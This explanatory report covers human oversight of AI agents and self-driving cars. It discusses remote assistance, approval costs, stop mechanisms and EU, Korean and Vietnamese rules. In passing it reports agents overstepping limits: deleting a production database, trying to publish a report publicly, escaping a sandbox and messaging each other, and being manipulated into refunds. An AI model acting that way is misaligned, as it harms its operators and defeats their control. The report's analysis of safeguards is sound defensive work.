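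Another case followed in Austin on January 12, 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes it step by step:

1. A bus stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended.
2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.
3. Three other vehicles passed the bus.
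4. The Waymo car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. A fourth vehicle passed, and then an agent in Michigan answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. The car's first action was right, and it would have stayed right if nobody had answered until the bus moved off.

Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or an agent without a US driving licence might explain the mistake. The agent was in Michigan, so the extra delay from Waymo's centres in the Philippines did not contribute. A delay of a fraction of a second is also unlikely to explain the mistake, because the arms were out throughout. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause or said what the agent could see.

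All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo supports this with a video in which a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it. That car could detect the danger itself, but the car in Austin asked for advice because it was unsure what it was seeing, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. A car can catch advice that conflicts with what its sensors detect, but this check offers much less protection when the advice is about something the car is unsure of.

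A wrong "yes" would only have kept an empty car waiting a little longer, but the wrong "no" sent it past children boarding a bus. A designer could require a second person to confirm any answer that releases a car from a stop like this one. If each person were independently wrong 1% of the time, both would be wrong only once in 10,000 cases. In practice, two people looking at the same unclear picture may make the same mistake. The second check would also lengthen the queue in a blackout.

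Wrong advice can't explain the whole problem. The NTSB's published account reports a wrong answer only in the January 12 case. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that a Waymo car passed another Austin bus on March 25, after the recall.

### How far the comparison with software agents goes

A person who waits for requests from a car or a software agent can help only with problems the machine has detected. Stopping usually does less harm with software, though, because a paused copying job can't block an ambulance the way a stopped car can. Many of the job's errors can also be reversed if the company has a good backup, unlike the injuries in San Francisco. The difference is smaller for an agent that sends payments or runs a service other people rely on.

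A moving car can't wait for a human to prevent a collision, so its software has to handle the next few seconds alone. A software agent can often wait for hours before a risky action, so a network delay of 250 milliseconds hardly matters. But an agent that doesn't wait can do far more in a few seconds than a car can, as the PocketOS deletion showed. Tesla's speed limit suggests a sensible precaution for when an overseer takes over from a software agent. The overseer could be limited to changing a few records until the result has been checked.

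Companies can train remote staff for a fairly narrow set of questions. Waymo certifies its remote staff separately for each type of request. The overseer of a general-purpose software agent may get a question about a database and then one about a contract, and is less likely to have practised either decision.

Surges in requests for help are a greater danger with software agents, because a company can start thousands of copies of an agent in minutes. In San Francisco, the number of cars waiting at once was limited by how many Waymo had in the area. If a login service fails, every copy of an agent that uses it may ask for help at the same time. The harness could group identical requests and send one answer to all the copies, much as Waymo can now mark a whole region as blacked out. This would clear the queue quickly, but a mistake like the one in Austin would then reach every agent that had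 asked.

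## Which form of oversight fits which deployment?

Grouping identical requests for help suits harmless actions better than risky ones. Designers can choose a form of oversight for each kind of action by answering six questions.

### Six questions

1. How soon could an error cause irreversible harm? If a person couldn't notice the error and stop the agent in that time, the control has to come before the action or work without a person.
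2. Can someone undo the action? If undoing it is cheap and complete, the agent can go ahead and a person can check the result later.
3. Is there a safe state? If so, the agent can wait there while someone thinks. If not, somebody or something has to keep the work going.
4. Can the overseer do the task? An overseer who knows what should happen can redirect the agent, and one who can also do the work can take over. An overseer who can tell only that something is wrong should stop the agent and call someone else.
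5. How many agents does each person watch? If requests arrive faster than the person can consider them, automatic checks have to settle most of them.
6. Could the agent or its inputs be hostile? If so, the overseer should cut off its access and should not rely on its description of what it is doing.

| Answers | Suitable control |
|---|---|
| Errors are cheap to undo | Let the agent act, and review the result |
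| The action is irreversible but rare, and it can wait | Prior approval |
| Harm comes too fast, or requests too often, for a person | Automatic block or stop |
| There is time and a safe state, and the overseer knows the correction | Pause, then redirection |
| There is time and a safe state, but the overseer doesn't know the correction or suspects an attack | Halt |
| No safe state exists | Takeover by a trained person on duty, with an automatic fallback until that person has control |

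A single job can need several forms of oversight. In the copying job, the overseer has until midnight to pause the agent and point it to the right column. If the job ends by deleting the old database, the agent should need approval for that step, because it takes seconds and happens only once. If an attacker has hidden instructions in a customer's record and the agent has begun to follow them, the overseer should halt the agent and revoke its access.

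Designers can also change which form of oversight fits a deployment. Railway's 48-hour delay let a person reverse a deletion, so deletions no longer needed approval. Giving each person fewer agents to watch has a similar effect, though it costs more.

### When approval is worth the trouble

Prior approval takes time, and people don't always catch the dangerous action. It pays for itself if

p × d × H > c

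Requiring approval saves money when the probability that an action is harmful, multiplied by the share of harmful actions the person catches and by the cost of the harm, exceeds the cost of one approval. Suppose an approval takes ten seconds of someone's time at $50 an hour, or about 14 cents. If one command in 10,000 would do $10,000 of damage and the person catches 13.6% of such commands, each approval prevents about 14 cents of damage on average and only breaks even. If the action is deleting a database, with a one in 1,000 chance of a $1 million loss, the same inattentive person prevents an average of $136 of damage per approval.

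In an experiment described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while Claude Code's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

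These people worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers are with real projects. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make the automatic check the default. But the decline during a session fits the evidence from pilots and other overseers.

Human review added little to the classifier. People blocked only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so using both would have caught 943, or 89.6%. People caught 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. A second reviewer helps less than the separate catch rates suggest, because some dangerous commands are hard for both to recognise. Backups and delays don't depend on anyone recognising the danger beforehand.

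People seem to give more thought to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 3% of individual permission requests and 39% of proposed plans. The plans may be wrong more often, but users can also compare a plan with what they wanted. Asking users to make a few larger decisions is probably better than asking them about every command.

### Seven deployments

The six questions lead to different combinations in practice:

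| Deployment | What decides the choice | Main oversight | Stop that works without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent in a sandbox | Mistakes inside are easy to discard | Redirection, with approval before work leaves the sandbox | Shut down the sandbox |
| Agent with production database access | Deletions are fast and may be permanent | Pause and redirection, with approval for deletions | Revoke the agent's own credentials |
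| Personal agent that shops and emails | Strangers can send it instructions, and the user is rarely watching | Approval for unusual payments and messages, with a delay before sending | Disconnect the accounts |
| Trading agent | Losses build faster than people can react | Automatic limits, then takeover by a trader | Broker refuses new orders |
| Customer-service agent | Customers may manipulate it, and each person covers many conversations | Automatic limits, with takeover of difficult conversations | Disable refunds for every copy |
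| Physical robot | It can injure someone in under a second | Automatic stop, with slow manual control afterwards | Emergency stop wired separately from the agent |
| Large team of agents | Nobody can read all the work | Automatic limits, with redirection of the shared plan | Cut off the whole team's access |

**A coding agent in a sandbox** can usually run without approvals, because the developer can throw away a bad result. Anthropic's engineers describe four ways an agent can do harm: exceeding its authority to solve a problem, misjudging how much an action will affect, following an attacker's planted instructions, or pursuing a goal of its own. They don't currently see the last of these in practice. A secure sandbox limits the damage in all four cases, but the finished code eventually has to leave it.

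Actions should therefore be checked carefully at the point where they leave the sandbox. Inside Anthropic, an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and a classifier blocked the attempt. Developers also need to monitor the sandbox itself, because agents can break out of it, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

**An agent with production database access** needs stricter limits on a few actions. It can copy records without asking, but the overseer should type a table's name before the agent may delete it. The agent also needs its own account, separate from the repair engineer's. Anthropic makes a similar exception to its automatic check, recommending that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

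**A personal agent** may have less supervision than either of these, because its user is doing something else. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026). Users know how to buy toothpaste or answer a friend, so they can easily take over, but only if they notice a problem. The agent could ask before paying a new seller, hold outgoing email for ten minutes and stop when it reaches a weekly spending limit. The email delay helps only if the user gets a notification that shows the actual message.

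Such agents also read text from strangers, who can try to redirect them. Anthropic commissioned a test of 72 attacks hidden in material an agent might read, with ten attempts at each, and none succeeded against three Claude models running with the automatic check. If repeats of the same attack don't count as separate trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%, by the rule of three. A spending limit caps the financial loss if an attack succeeds.

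**A trading agent** can do a lot of damage before anyone reacts. Suppose a faulty one buys $100,000 of shares every second. An overseer who takes 27 seconds to stop it, as in the copying example, leaves the company with $2.7 million of unwanted shares. An automatic limit of $200,000 stops it after two seconds, but the company still owns $200,000 of shares and would lose $6,000 if their price fell 3%. Halting the agent doesn't put the company in a safe state, so a trader has to decide whether to keep the shares or sell them.

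**A customer-service agent** deals with people who have a reason to mislead it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine, where it sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. A later version, with better tools and a second AI agent as its "CEO", did much better at Anthropic, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

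A fixed limit would have contained those losses however persuasive the customers were, but limiting single transactions isn't enough. If an agent can refund $50 without approval and handles 1,000 conversations a day, customers who share a successful trick could cost the company $50,000 in a day. A $2,000 daily limit on total refunds would stop the losses much sooner and alert a person, who could then take over the disputed conversations.

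**A physical robot** leaves even less time. An arm moving at two metres a second travels a metre before an overseer with a half-second reaction time can press a button. Sensors therefore have to trigger the stop, and anyone nearby should be able to do so too. The safest way to stop depends on the task. Cutting all power could be wrong for a robot holding a heavy part, because it must keep its grip. A person who then takes control should move the arm slowly, as Tesla's remote staff do with a stuck car.

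**A large team of agents** can send more requests than human approvers can handle. If 1,000 agents each send one request an hour and each decision takes 30 seconds, the company needs more than eight people working without a break. If automatic checks settle 99% of the requests, the rest take one person five minutes an hour. That person can spend time on the plan the agents share, since a correction there reaches all of them.

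Agents can also pass errors or bad instructions to each other. Perez reports that in the July 2026 incident, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages through a shared store of software components. Overseers of a team of agents therefore need to be able to block communication between agents as well as stop each one.

### A stop beneath the steering

Most of these designs combine steering with a stop, because an overseer whose correction misfires needs a control that doesn't rely on the agent.

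Perez argues that the agent should not be able to judge whether a valid stop command applies to it, and identifies six places where someone could intervene:

| Place to intervene | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The model | The harness may still carry out actions the model has already requested |
| Connections to tools and services | The agent may retry or find another route |
| The server running the agent's program | Someone may restart the program on another server |
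| The servers running the model | The agent's program may continue with calls already issued |
| The processors | Existing export controls cover who can acquire them, not how people use them |
| The power supply | Logs may be lost, and changes to outside systems remain |

Different companies often control the places where an agent can be stopped or restricted. A business that deploys an agent can usually revoke its access to a database, but it can't shut down the model provider's servers. Before the agent starts work, the business should test which controls it has and whether a halt also stops background scripts and sub-agents.

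Agents can also be made to stop automatically unless someone allows them to continue. Perez describes proposals for processors that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews their authorisation. A company could do the same in software by giving agents credentials that expire after 15 minutes unless an overseer renews them. If the overseer falls ill or loses the connection, the agents lose access without anyone having to notice a fault. The company would have to make sure that access doesn't expire halfway through a change, and that people don't come to renew it as automatically as they approve commands.

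### What the rules require

The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the part of the EU's AI Act that covers human oversight. It applies to *high-risk* systems, a legal category based mainly on what a system is for. Under Article 14(4), providers must design these systems so that overseers can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand a system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
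- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

The power to override an output goes further than the power to stop the system. An official could, for example, grant a benefit the system had refused. But an agent's output may be an email or payment that nobody can reverse. The final item lists intervention and interruption as alternatives, so a provider could plausibly comply by offering a stop button but no way to redirect a running agent.

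These duties don't apply yet because an amendment in July 2026 postponed them, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) by the law firm White & Case. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education or critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into regulated products. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the same dates.

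Many agents will remain outside Article 14 even then. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants would probably be high-risk, while one that copies customer records or buys groceries probably would not. The amendment also removed machinery from the products that must meet the full high-risk rules, and left the EU to write separate requirements for it. A factory robot may therefore face different rules from a medical device.

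Other countries require even less. Of the forty AI laws, standards and company policies in Perez's survey, the seven with a binding stop requirement let an authority order a halt, oblige a company to carry one out, or require a system to have the ability built in. Only three of the seven cover systems that are already running:

- Under the EU AI Act, the overseer or the organisation using the system can stop it, but no public authority has the power to press the stop button.
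- In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. No dedicated body is responsible for doing so.
- In Vietnam, developers and providers must respond to a serious incident with measures such as suspending or recalling the system, and state agencies can order a suspension when necessary.

The other four target the service or its use. California, for instance, requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has removed the system's ability to label AI-generated content. The customer must then stop using the system, which keeps running for everyone else.

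Perez's survey shows a gap in the rules for general-purpose agents. It excluded rules for older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, so more rules than the seven it found may require an automated system to stop. Even the EU's requirement doesn't define "safe state", although what counts as safe differs greatly between a database agent and a trading agent. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, has not become law. It would require large developers to be able to stop a model's output, cut off access, suspend a dangerous pattern of use and shut a system down.

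Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct in September 2026 and intends it to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft ranks human control above finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Microsoft's models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around a rule.

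If the agent at PocketOS had followed that last principle, it would have stopped when its credential failed to match and done no damage. But a code of conduct works only to the extent that training makes a model follow it, and Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. The code could make agents easier to stop and redirect, but a company would still need a way to stop an agent that violates it.

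### Do these products ask too much of users?

When OpenAI launched an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because they could interrupt the agent, take over its browser or stop a task. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, argue that such promises make users responsible for safety without giving them the means to ensure it. They say effective oversight needs knowledge of the system, a useful view of its actions, meaningful control and timely intervention. Companies tend to give users buttons for intervening but neglect the knowledge and visibility they need to decide when to use them.

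One example comes from their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then combined the averages, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic test, and the researchers found the mistake only when they reviewed the agent's work. A user with a stop button would have had no obvious reason to press it.

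Passi and Singh want builders to let users click on part of a result and see the steps that produced it. Organisations that deploy agents should decide in advance who can halt an agent or revoke its credentials, and give those people enough time and training. Otherwise, users may take the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing.

The best argument for leaving some oversight with users is that nobody else knows what they want. A company can block a suspicious payment, but it can't know whether a customer would accept a different brand of toothpaste. Users of personal agents may also have no employer to provide training or review. A user who connects a bank account and ignores clear warnings bears some responsibility too.

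This reply justifies asking users about their preferences and goals, but not relying on them to spot a dangerous command among hundreds of harmless ones, which Anthropic's testers usually failed to do. Builders can do much of that work with automatic checks, spending limits and delays. In the fruit-fly case, catching the mistake depended on both the user and the builder. It took scientific knowledge that the builder may not have had, and a record of the agent's steps that the builder had to make readable.

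### Should the law require approval?

Regulators could respond to these problems by requiring a person to approve every action. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that such rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", as quoted by jc-aiwiki, an online wiki about AI. Anthropic wanted regulators to focus on whether people are in a position to oversee agents effectively, rather than prescribe particular ways of interacting with them.

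Its later experiment supports the point about approving everything, and data from real use also supports it, though less clearly. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The comparison also leaves out sessions that the safety systems didn't flag.

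A supporter of mandates can reply that a flexible standard is hard to enforce. An inspector can easily check whether an agent needs permission to delete a database, but establishing that an overseer is "in a position" to intervene is much harder. Perez notes that existing rules already leave much of this judgement to companies. Under the EU AI Act, for example, an organisation must suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, but the organisation depends on the provider for the instructions and for most of what it knows about the system. Companies that benefit from fewer interruptions may also be too quick to decide that an interruption is unnecessary.

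That reply is strongest for a short list of irreversible actions. Even for these, a regulator could let companies choose between requiring confirmation and imposing a delay long enough for someone to undo the action. Either could have saved PocketOS's database, while requiring approval for every command would have given the founder hundreds more requests to click through.

The AI Act already requires one interaction in this selective way. When a high-risk system remotely identifies someone from biometric data, such as their face, Article 14(5) forbids the organisation using it to act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Law enforcement and border authorities can be exempt where the law considers the requirement disproportionate. An inspector can easily check whether two people confirmed a match, but not how carefully they examined it.
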